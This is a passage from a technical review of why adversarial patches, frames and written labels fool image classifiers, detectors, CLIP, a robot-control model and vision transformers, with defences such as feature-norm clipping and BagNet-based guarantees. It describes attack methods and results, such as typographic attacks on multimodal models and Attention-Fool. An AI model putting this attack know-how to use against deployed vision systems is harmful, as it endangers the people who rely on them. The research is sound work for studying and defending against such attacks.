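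Removing VGG16's padding lowered the correlation to 0.38. This doesn't prove that padding is the source, because VGG16 had learned its weights with padding and removing it disrupts much else. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test by training small networks from scratch with different kinds of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.21 with reflected pixels and 0.20 with no padding. Reflection fills the padding with copies of nearby pixels, so it creates hardly any artificial edge.

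The signal also spreads inwards from the edge, because every layer mixes neighbouring values. In VGG16, the position of a point is much easier to read from the last layers than from the first. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that convolutional layers can exploit absolute position even far from the boundary. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), position information survives the averaging before the logits because the network encodes it channel by channel. A channel is one of the numbers the network stores at every grid position, and averaging over the grid keeps the channels separate.

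Position signals can change what a network detects. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examined a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one image of a road scene and missed it in the next. When the researchers fed the detector an all-zero image, they saw lines near the borders of its feature grids. Padding caused these lines, which spread inwards layer by layer. A traffic light that fell on one of them got a score of only 7%. When the researchers shifted the scene up or down, the detector found the light with a high score.

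The effect on ordinary classification looks much smaller. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched ResNet-50 for filters that respond differently to the padded border than to edges inside the picture. They found 81, or 2% of those examined, and switched them to reflection padding, which removes the signal. The average probability changed by more than 7% for 37 of the 1,000 classes, but only 67 of the 5,000 photographs whose logits changed most got a different label.

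Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a row of zeros anywhere in a picture would trigger these filters and make the network unpredictable. Żołna and colleagues tested black borders, which lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. This is only a rough check on the warning, because ResNet-50 first subtracts an average colour from every picture, so a zero inside the network corresponds to a middling grey rather than black. Still, if triggering border detectors were enough to fool a network, a plain border would probably do more harm.

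Adversarial frames work even though edge pixels might be expected to matter less than others. With zero padding, a three-by-three filter uses an interior pixel in nine computations, an edge pixel in six and a corner pixel in four. Alsallakh and colleagues show that these differences multiply from layer to layer, so pixels at the edge have far fewer paths to the output.

Alrasheedi and Zhong cite the work on padding as a reason for attacking the edge, but the link between padding and adversarial frames remains a conjecture. Padding can't be necessary, at any rate. A standard vision transformer needs no ring of zeros, because its squares don't overlap, yet frames fooled it almost every time. (A transformer does receive the position of each square explicitly, so it could still treat the edge in a special way.)

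A simpler explanation is that a frame touches more of the network's grid positions than a patch of the same area. The last grid of ResNet-50 has 49 positions for a 224-by-224 picture, and 24 of them lie along the edge. A square patch with the same area as a one-pixel frame is about 30 pixels wide and overlaps at most four positions. The frame can therefore add a little evidence for the wrong class at nearly half of the positions that the network averages, though only a thin strip of the frame falls in each. In a vision transformer with the usual 16-pixel squares, a frame touches 52 of the 196 tokens.

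Reach might also explain why a frame of width 1 lowers accuracy more when the picture is enlarged to make room for it than when the photograph is shrunk first. Accuracy was 10.53% with enlarging and 33.87% with shrinking, although the frames had almost the same number of pixels, 900 and 892, and each was trained for its own method. Alsallakh and colleagues found that ResNet pads a 224-pixel input unevenly, in effect only at the top and left. A single extra pixel in each direction corrects this and enlarges the last grid from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8. By the same arithmetic, the grid is also 8 by 8 for pictures of 226 to 232 pixels, the sizes that Żołna and colleagues got by enlarging. The extra row and column are centred almost exactly on the bottom and right sides of the frame, which in the smaller picture lie about 30 pixels beyond the nearest centre. Training frames for 224- and 225-pixel inputs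 and comparing them would test this explanation, and training frames against networks that pad by reflection would test the role of padding.

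## Whether a patch is an exaggerated object

Brown and colleagues argue that networks learn to name the most salient thing in a photograph because each training photograph has only one correct label. If a toaster patch works by being more salient than any real object, it is in effect an exaggerated toaster. Alternatively, it may have no real connection to toasters and raise the toaster logit through some quirk of the network. Karmon and colleagues doubted the salience account because of what they saw in heatmaps, but according to *IAP* many defences still rely on that account to locate patches.

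### What networks learn from a single label

The premise about labels is correct. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to label every object in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The labelers found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the photographs.

The premise about salience is weaker. ImageNet's creators collected photographs by typing class names into search engines, then asked people only whether each photograph contained that class, not which object stood out. In 650 of the 2,156 photographs, most people in the later study chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) adds that judging which object dominates is subjective, and that many photographs contain several equally prominent objects.

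Networks still predicted the official label for those 650 photographs much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, in photographs officially labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, people tend to see a military uniform as the main object, but networks often predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks have learned that uniforms often appear in pickelhaube photographs, but not the reverse.

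So networks learn to guess which object the label refers to, and a less prominent but more distinctive object can determine the prediction. A patch could do the same. But "distinctive" here means "strong evidence for one label", which is what an attacker designs a patch to be.

### The prediction about object detectors

Brown and colleagues also expected an object detector to label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture. This prediction doesn't depend on how one defines salience. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box separately, so it doesn't have to choose one label for the whole picture.

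*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) pasted the toaster patch into a photograph and ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, which still recognised the other objects. This is very weak evidence for half of the prediction, because a harmless sticker would have given the same result. The patch was made for different networks, and patches often do little to a network they were not made for. The other half of the prediction went untested, because the 20 object classes in the paper's experiments don't include toasters.

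When Liu and colleagues trained a patch against the detector itself, it stopped detecting the other objects. A 20-by-20-pixel patch in the top left corner, with "tv" as its target class, cut the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 75.1% to 1.0%. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that the earlier method doesn't limit pixel values to the valid range, so these patches could not exist in a real image. Its own method uses only valid colours and still disrupts the detection of objects that the patch doesn't touch.

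These attacks don't refute the prediction, which was about a patch made to fool a classifier. Liu and colleagues trained their patch on annotations that listed it as the only object in each picture, so the training rewarded hiding everything else. The attacks do show that a small pattern can suppress the evidence for objects far from it as well as add evidence for its own class.

Even ordinary objects sometimes disrupt the detection of other objects without covering them. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others at many positions. At 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones, it still substantially changed their detection. An exaggerated toaster might therefore do the same, so a patch that makes a detector miss a few objects could still be an exaggerated object.

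### A real toaster as a control

Brown and colleagues tested this more directly by using a photograph of a real toaster as a control. The photograph did much worse than the patch, so the patch must contain more than an ordinary view of a toaster.

That could be an exaggeration of what makes toasters recognisable, or something unrelated to toasters. The comparison is also uneven, because the patch came from a long search and the control was a single picture. The most effective of a thousand toaster photographs might have done considerably better than that picture.

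Disguised patches are more informative because they evidently work without the overall look of their target, although they need more space. Brown and colleagues trained some patches to stay close to a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness. Karmon and colleagues reported that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to reach roughly 90% success, compared with 10% for an undisguised one.

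Adversarial frames support the same conclusion. A border four pixels wide has almost no room for the shape of an object, yet it reliably made the classifier output every target class tested. The border can still contain colours and fine textures, so these results are stronger evidence that the attacks don't contain a miniature picture of the object than that they don't contain exaggerated features of it.

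### Resemblance to the target

Many patches look something like their targets. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes, beaks and overall shapes in theirs, especially in those limited to valid colours, although the training does not require a resemblance that people can see.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether other people also see a resemblance between these patches and the network's wrong answers. They showed about 200 people 22 photographs containing the patches and asked them to choose between the network's wrong answer and a random label from another photograph in the set, with example pictures of both classes. 87% of the people chose the network's answer more often than chance, and the group as a whole did so for every photograph.

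These figures overstate the agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's answer 73.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. They then tested people on ten abstract patterns that a network classifies with over 99% confidence. People chose the network's label 50% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the pattern, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network classified a pattern with a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

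These patterns filled the whole image, so the result may not carry over to patches. If it does, people recognise a colour or a texture in a patch and work out the rest from the options they are given.

The frames of Żołna and colleagues also suggest a role for surface features. When the researchers retrain the frame, the classifier's most common wrong answer is still "maypole", so something about maypoles must suit a thin border. The researchers suggest the bright colours, but did not test this.

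Some classes are much easier targets than others. Karmon and colleagues recorded the average score, from 0 to 1, that the network gave each target class when they added its universal patch, in valid colours, to photographs of various things:

| Target class | On banana photographs | On bullet-train photographs | On daisy photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Tree frog | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
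| Jaguar | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| iPod | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Monitor | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Volcano | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

They suggest that a baseball is recognisable from local detail, whereas a volcano depends on the layout of a whole scene, which doesn't fit into 2% of an image. The jaguar's spots and the monitor's poor result are consistent with this. The iPod is harder to explain this way, since its score depends heavily on what else is in the photograph. They call the explanation no more than a guess because they had only 14 target classes. If it is right, the difficulty of a target depends on what the real object looks like, which would be odd if patches were unrelated to objects.

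### When an ordinary picture is enough

In at least one case, an ordinary picture did more damage than an optimised patch. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They ran it 500 times on ten simulated tasks, and inserted either an optimised patch or a plain picture of a robot gripper into the camera image. The picture or patch appeared for three or ten short intervals of ten video frames each. The table gives the share of tasks completed, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

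| Inserted image | Three intervals | Ten intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| Picture of a gripper | 30.4% | 4.4% |

Without any inserted image, the model completed 54.4% of tasks.

The optimised patch was trained to maximise the error in one component of the robot's movements on recorded demonstrations, but the outcome measured here was task failure, which a large error of that kind need not cause. The gripper picture probably had an advantage specific to this robot. Horiba and colleagues had trained the model to work without its wrist camera, so it had to locate its own gripper from a single outside view, where a second gripper could easily mislead it. They didn't measure how many tasks the model completed with another ordinary picture, such as a cup, so the gripper's appearance may matter less than it seems.

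The two images also had different effects inside the model. Horiba and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise the optimised patch from the model's internal activity. It responded to every video frame containing a square of random noise, but to only 6% of frames with a white square and 2% with a black one. A detector trained on the gripper picture responded to 20% of the noise frames. By this measure, the optimised patch has more in common with noise than the gripper picture does.

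Optimisation can also make a patch look more like an object. *TRAP* (2026) describes attacks on GraspVLA, a robot model that marks the object it has to pick up with a box. In several cases the model put the box on the patch. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the patch had gradually taken on the texture of the object, for example a green knife.

### Written labels

A written word can mislead some models without looking anything like the object it names. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, often misclassified everyday objects with handwritten labels stuck on them. They then printed words at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the target class came first. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of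 the pixels, which is comparable to the toaster patch on a different model. "Trash" produced "waste container" on 95% of photographs, but "meow" produced "Siamese cat" on only 47%.

These attacks need no gradients, but they involved some searching. Goh and colleagues looked for words that strongly affected individual neurons and tried short class names to see which worked.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. The models had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than when the researchers covered the writing. One version of CLIP fell from 99% to 34%, so it chose the written word about two times out of three. Large chat models of the time did better. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99% to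 91%, and GPT-4o from 99% to 97%.

Training data makes a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one network design trained on ten different datasets, and the copies' accuracy with the notes in view ranged from 68% to 92%. *Dyslexify* traces the effect of misleading text to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that each compute their own attention weights. These heads pass information about text to the token that CLIP uses for its answer. Switching them off improved accuracy by up to 22% on photographs with misleading text and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones.

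So the label works because the model recognizes the written word. The word "trash" is not an exaggerated bin, nor is it a pattern that only a network responds to, since people understand it too. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so the object and the symbol are largely interchangeable as inputs to those neurons.

### How far the two accounts compete

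Overlap between features is a plausible reason why some patterns affect only a network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Suppose ten unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature for shiny metal. A pattern that activates all ten at strength 10 adds 10 × 10 × 0.1 = 10 to the metal feature, with no metal in view. The paper shows that attacks can exploit such overlaps, and argues that the overlaps help explain why some classes are more vulnerable than others. It doesn't establish how much they contribute to the effect of patches.

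Training a patch doesn't favour this route over drawing actual shiny metal. The gradient measures only how much each pixel raises the target's score, so a patch is likely to combine features that people recognise with others that they don't. The mixture probably depends on what the patch has to do. Zhou and Firestone conjecture that visible attacks which work under many conditions and on many networks will tend to resemble their targets, at least when the networks are about as accurate as people. Pintor and colleagues' patches partly fit this conjecture. They also raised their target's score on GoogLeNet, which wasn't used to make them, so they can't depend only on quirks of the original networks, though they may depend on features that networks share and people don't see.

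The two accounts disagree mainly about whether a person could name the target from the patch alone, and whether a real object could work as well as the patch. For ImageNet classifiers, the evidence so far suggests that people can sometimes name the target when given a list of options, and that an ordinary photograph does not work as well as the patch.

Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An ImageNet classifier has no label for "a sticker that looks a bit like a toaster", so it can't make this distinction.

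The salience account is most misleading in implying that a network first picks out an object and then names it. The convolutional networks that Brown and colleagues attacked have no separate step for choosing an object.

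## Why a small region can decide a convolutional network's answer

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 in effect scores every class at each position of its last feature grid, then averages the scores over the grid. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) identify two weaknesses in this design. Each position responds to a very large part of the picture, so a small patch can affect many positions, and averaging doesn't limit how much any one position can add to the final score.

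### Averaging features and averaging scores

ResNet-50 averages the feature vectors f at the 49 positions of its last grid, then computes the logit of each class c from the result, using a weight vector w(c) and a constant b(c). Both steps only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights, so they give the same answer in either order:

z(c) = w(c) · (1/49 Σ f(i)) + b(c) = 1/49 Σ (w(c) · f(i) + b(c))

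The sum runs over the 49 positions, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The last bracket is the local evidence for class c at position i, which is the logit the class would get if every position had the same features as position i. The real logit is exactly the average of the local evidence over the 49 positions.

This equality holds for networks such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which average their last grid and then apply a single layer. VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, instead passes its last grid through three further layers, so its logit is not a simple average. Those layers also use weighted sums with no upper limit, so a few very large values could still dominate.

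Suppose a patch changes three of the 49 positions, removing all the evidence for the true class there and adding a lot for the target class:

| | Score at 46 positions | Score at 3 positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 10 | 0 | 9.39 |
| Target class | 0 | 160 | 9.80 |
| Target class, scores clipped at 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.22 |

The target class wins, although 46 positions contain no evidence for it. Clipping every score at 20 cuts the target's average to 1.22 but doesn't affect the true class, because its scores never exceed 10.

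A patch that changes only a few positions can still decide the answer if the target class scores high enough there. If it changes k positions in this way, the target class needs a score above 10 × (49 − k)/k at each of them. That is 480 for one position, about 153 for three and about 31 for twelve. If scores can't exceed 20, the patch has to change at least 17 positions for the target class to win.

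### How much of the picture each position sees

The receptive field of a position is the part of the input image that can influence it. This field grows with every layer. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three successive three-by-three filters, which together cover seven by seven pixels. The field grows faster when a layer moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time, as several layers of ResNet-50 do.

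According to Xiang and colleagues, each position in ResNet-50's last grid has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels. The field extends about 241 pixels in every direction from its centre, and the picture is only 224 pixels wide, so a patch anywhere in the picture lies within the receptive field of all 49 positions.

Most pixels in the receptive field affect the output very weakly, because pixels near the centre have many more routes to the output than pixels near the edge. Along one dimension of the three-filter example, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

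Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that with many layers, the influence of pixels across a unit's receptive field approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. Making a network four times as deep quadruples the full field but only doubles the width of the region with most of the influence.

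The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as similar weights in every layer, but measurements on trained networks agree with it fairly well. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field, the part that noticeably influences the output, was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after.

Yu, Chen and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels for ResNet-50 (*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, 2021). The network's 49 grid positions are 32 pixels apart, so a circle of that radius covers about 15 of them. By this rough estimate, a small patch near the middle of a picture strongly influences about a third of the grid, and a patch in a corner influences less.

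### What a patch does to the local scores

Xiang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. Their patch covered 3% of the pixels, or a square about 39 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 image. They optimised a separate patch for each photograph at five random places, kept the best result, and counted any wrong answer as a success. This is much easier than a universal or targeted attack.

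They then looked at which class had the most local evidence at each position, and counted how often it was the wrong one:

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, no patch | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong final predictions, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the share of wrong local predictions rose by 24.5 percentage points, or about 12 of the 49 positions, which is close to the estimate from the effective receptive field. On ImageNette, nearly 44% of the positions still favoured the correct class after the attack, yet the network classified fewer than 1% of the photographs correctly.

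On ImageNet images without a patch, three in five local predictions were wrong, even though ResNet-50 normally gets about 76% of photographs right. Evidently, the average can favour the right class even when most positions are wrong. The wrong positions probably favour many different classes, or favour them only weakly, so a minority of positions with high scores for one class can decide the answer, whether those scores come from the photographed object or from a patch.

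These percentages don't show how much each weakness contributes. After the attack, most local predictions were wrong on all three datasets, so a majority vote might often have failed too. The score sizes are better evidence that averaging matters. Xiang and colleagues plotted all the local scores above 20 in the attacked ImageNet photographs and found extremely high ones for the wrong class. The other two datasets gave similar results.

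Such high scores add little to accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Xiang and colleagues limited every local score in ResNet-50 to between 0 and 15, accuracy on unaltered ImageNette photographs fell only from 99.6% to 99.5%. With an upper limit of 5, it was 99.0%. However, ImageNette is an easy test, and a limit might reduce accuracy more with 1,000 classes.

### Limiting the size of features

Yu and colleagues studied universal patches and measured the feature vectors. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Local evidence depends on this length and on how closely the vector's direction matches that of the class weights. An attacker can keep increasing the evidence by making the vector longer, even after the direction matches perfectly.

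They argue that a successful patch must produce long vectors. Its influence is concentrated around one place, so the positions there have to change enough to outweigh all the others. They estimated from the measured effective radius that the largest change at any position must be at least 2.2 times the average length of the vectors in the unaltered photograph. This bound held for 99.2% of the photographs they tested with a patch covering 5% of the picture. The derivation relies on several approximations, such as treating the two classes' weight vectors as perpendicular, so the bound is an estimate rather than a strict law, though it fits the data well.

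The effect builds up through the network. The change at the centre of the patch was 1.05 times the average length near the input, 1.80 and 2.98 times at two later stages, and 3.39 times in the last grid. The example with three positions therefore probably exaggerates how concentrated the effect is. The version with twelve positions, each scoring about three times as high as an ordinary one, is closer to these measurements, although length is not the same as local evidence.

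To test whether the long vectors matter, Yu and colleagues shortened them. Their method computes the average length of the vectors in a grid and shrinks any vector longer than 1.1 times that average, without changing its direction. They applied this after every block of layers in networks that others had already trained. It adds no weights to learn and about 5% more computation in ResNet-50. They then made new toaster patches against the altered networks, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence:

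| Network | Accuracy, no patch | Same, with clipping | Accuracy with patch | Same, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

This is strong evidence for the second weakness. Limiting the size of the features restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the filters and the full receptive fields stayed the same. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3 to 6 percentage points. These results come from tests against particular attacks, so they don't guarantee protection against others.

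Even with clipping, ResNet-50 still lost about 14 points to the patch. Yu and colleagues suspect that it failed on one image of chocolate sauce because the sauce's faint texture produced short vectors, which even a shortened patch vector could outweigh. Clipping at too few stages of the network also gave less protection, which makes sense if the effect grows from stage to stage.

The patch's shape had a small effect. With a slightly stricter limit, the clipped ResNet-50 kept 58.3% accuracy against a square patch and 55.4% against one four times as wide as it was high. A long patch spreads its influence over more positions, so it depends less on extreme values at any one position. By the same reasoning, clipping should help less against an adversarial frame, which touches the whole edge of the grid, but Yu and colleagues tested only squares and rectangles.

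Yu and colleagues also conclude that a patch leaves most feature vectors essentially unaffected. This seems to conflict with the ImageNet results of Xiang and colleagues, where correct local predictions fell from 40.1% to 15.6%, so at least three in five of the correct positions became wrong. The discrepancy may be partly because Xiang and colleagues made a new patch for each photograph, which could exploit positions where the correct class was only just ahead. With 1,000 classes, a small change in a vector can change the top class. The prediction may therefore change at many positions even if the vectors change by a large amount at only a few.

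### Limiting the reach of a patch

The other weakness is easier to study in networks with small receptive fields. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a network, BagNet, to make classification easier to interpret. They replaced many of ResNet-50's three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which combine only the numbers at a single position. The three versions of BagNet have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

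Each position can then respond only to its own small square, and the network averages the local scores regardless of how the squares fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Real photographs can cause similar errors. BagNet and VGG-16 both classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, apparently because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple.

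Small receptive fields limit how many positions a patch can touch. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and grid positions s pixels apart, Xiang and colleagues give the largest number of affected positions along each side as

(p + r − 1)/s, rounded up

The 17-pixel BagNet has a 26 by 26 grid of positions spaced 8 pixels apart. A 39-pixel patch can affect at most 7 by 7 of them, or 49 of 676, which is about 7% of the grid. In ResNet-50, the same patch can in principle affect the whole grid.

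This limit alone doesn't protect the network, because BagNet still takes an ordinary average. If the other 627 positions each give the true class a score of 10, a patch can change the answer by giving the target class a score of about 130 at each of the 49 positions it affects. The network also needs a limit on the scores. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues compared with their own, passes each local score u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which keeps it between −1 and 1. A patch that affects k positions can then give the target class a lead of at most 2k at those positions. If the true class leads by more than 2k over the rest of the grid, no patch of that size can change the answer.

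On ImageNet, Clipped BagNet guaranteed a correct answer for 13.4% of photographs against a patch covering 1% of the picture, and for 3.1% against one covering 3%. These figures are low partly because a guarantee has to hold for every possible patch in every position, including ones that no attacker would find.

Xiang and colleagues also compared BagNets with different receptive fields, after adding a step that discards the most suspicious part of the grid. With a patch covering 6.2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, the results were:

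| Receptive field | Accuracy, no patch | Guaranteed accuracy with any such patch |
|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 87.9% | 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 75.0% | 37.5% |

Smaller receptive fields gave stronger guarantees here, as expected from the first weakness, but reduced ordinary classification accuracy. On ImageNette, with patches covering up to 3% of the image, the 17-pixel version had slightly better guarantees than the 9-pixel one, but only because the 9-pixel version lost too much ordinary accuracy.

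Small receptive fields reduce accuracy much more than clipping features does. The 17-pixel BagNet classified 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50, and clipping its scores lowered this to 49.5%. The loss from small fields was about 4 points on ImageNette and 12 on CIFAR-10. Clipping also reduces accuracy more when the fields are small. On ImageNette, limiting local scores to between 0 and 5 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than a point, but lowered the 17-pixel BagNet's from 95.9% to 87.9% and the 9-pixel BagNet's from 92.5% to 73.8%. Xiang and colleagues explain that few squares this small are recognisable on their own, so those few need high scores to decide the answer.

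BagNet is an extreme design, but some ordinary networks behave similarly. Brendel and Bethge masked many separate squares of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up local evidence, the changes in a class's score from masking each square should sum to the change from masking them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNet-50, combined information from distant parts of the picture more. A network that only adds up local evidence can't use the rest of the scene to discount a toaster pattern, even when the scene makes a toaster unlikely.

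### Newer convolutional networks

Some recent convolutional networks have much larger filters, which widen the effective receptive field. This could make patches more effective, because a patch would strongly influence more positions. But each position could also use more of the surrounding picture, which might make it harder for a patch to determine the features there.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, studied RepLKNet, whose largest filters are 31 by 31 pixels on its internal grids. When they hid the parts of each photograph that held half of the information about the main object, RepLKNet's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The accuracy of a version trained the same way but with three-by-three filters fell by 62 points. Full-image perturbations made on a vision transformer, with a cap of 0.03 on each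 value, fooled RepLKNet 39% of the time and ResNet-50 48% of the time.

So a wide receptive field doesn't make a network fragile in general. But Chen and colleagues didn't test optimised patches. A black square only removes evidence, whereas a patch also adds evidence for a wrong class. Their closest test replaced each photograph's background with one from another class, chosen at random. RepLKNet classified 88% of these pictures correctly, compared with 79% for ResNet-50. But a natural background isn't designed to produce extreme features, and RepLKNet averages its last grid, so a few very large values could still decide its answer.

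## Why a patch draws attention in a vision transformer

ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions in its last grid with equal weight, whatever the picture shows, while a vision transformer computes the weights from each picture. A patch can therefore increase its own weight as well as change the information that the network mixes in.

### The attention formula

In each layer, an attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight of token j in updating token i depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

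score: s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

weight: α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m))

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the sum runs over every token m. The formula is the same softmax that turns logits into probabilities, so the weights for each query add up to 1. The head then computes the weighted average of the values, Σ α(i, j) v(j), and the layer adds the combined result of its heads to token i.

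A 224-by-224 picture cut into 16-pixel squares gives 196 tokens. The class token, the extra one that collects information for the logits, makes 197. Suppose a query gives all of them a score of 0, and then one token's score rises:

| Score of one token | Its attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 99% |

The weight climbs this steeply because softmax uses exponentials. At a score of 5, the token contributes e^5, or about 148, to a sum in which the other 196 tokens contribute 1 each. At a score of 10, the head passes on almost nothing but that token's value. Token i still keeps its content from before the layer, so one such head doesn't erase the object from the network, but this can happen in many heads and layers.

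Each query has its own softmax, but a single change to the patch's key can raise its score for all 197 queries if they have a direction in common. Moving the key by Δ changes its score for query i by q(i) · Δ / √d. Suppose d is 64, so √d is 8, and a typical query extends 10 units along the shared direction. Moving the key 8 units that way raises its score for that query by 10 × 8 / 8 = 10. For a query that extends only 8 units, the score still rises by 8, which is enough to give the patch 94% of the weight. If half the queries pointed the opposite way, the same move would lower the score for that half.

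### Moving one key towards the queries

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Give Me Your Attention* that trained transformers come close to this favourable case. In the heads they plotted, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away. Moving a single key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for most queries.

The first experiment used random tokens. The attacker could change one token, by a limited amount per entry, and succeeded if that token received at least 99% of the attention weight from at least 95% of the queries. A smaller change was enough when the query and key matrices were larger, when the vectors had more entries, and when the average of the inputs was further from zero. An average far from zero separates the queries from the keys because the two matrices map it to different points.

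Real transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long, and their normalisation layers add learned offsets that move the average away from zero. Training also enlarges the matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can multiply a vector's length by. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this value for the product of the query and key matrices in the first layer. It was about 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, with heavily altered copies of the photographs. DeiT-B was harder to fool than ViT-B, though, so this value alone doesn't predict how vulnerable a network is.

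An ordinary gradient attack makes little use of this weakness. Changing a token affects a head's output through both the token's value and the attention weights, and the gradient is the sum of the two effects. In the first six layers, the part through the weights was typically about a twentieth as large as the part through the values. The attacker's steps therefore mostly improve the value, as if the weights were fixed. The gap narrows in later layers. In the twelfth, the part through the weights was about a quarter as large as the part through the values in ViT-B, and nearly half as large in the smaller ViT-T.

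The Attention-Fool attack adds a term to the usual objective. This term rewards high attention scores for the patch's key, either from all queries or only from the class token's query. It uses the scores before softmax because the attention weights respond too weakly at first. The derivative of a weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is only 0.005 when the weight is 0.5%. Raising the score by 0.1 then adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the weight, even though raising it by 10 would give the patch's key nearly all the attention.

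Some heads are easier to manipulate than others, so the objective combines them with a smooth maximum, which lets the search concentrate on the easier ones. It also rescales each head's queries and keys to a common average length. This rescaling matters a great deal, because without it ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy under attack.

Lovisotto and colleagues made a separate 16-by-16-pixel patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They put it in the top left corner, where it exactly replaced one of the transformer's squares, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel picture and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The table gives the remaining accuracy. "Momentum" means that each step of the search carries over part of the previous steps, and the attention term here targets the class token:

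| Network | No patch | Ordinary attack | With attention term | Ordinary attack with momentum | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
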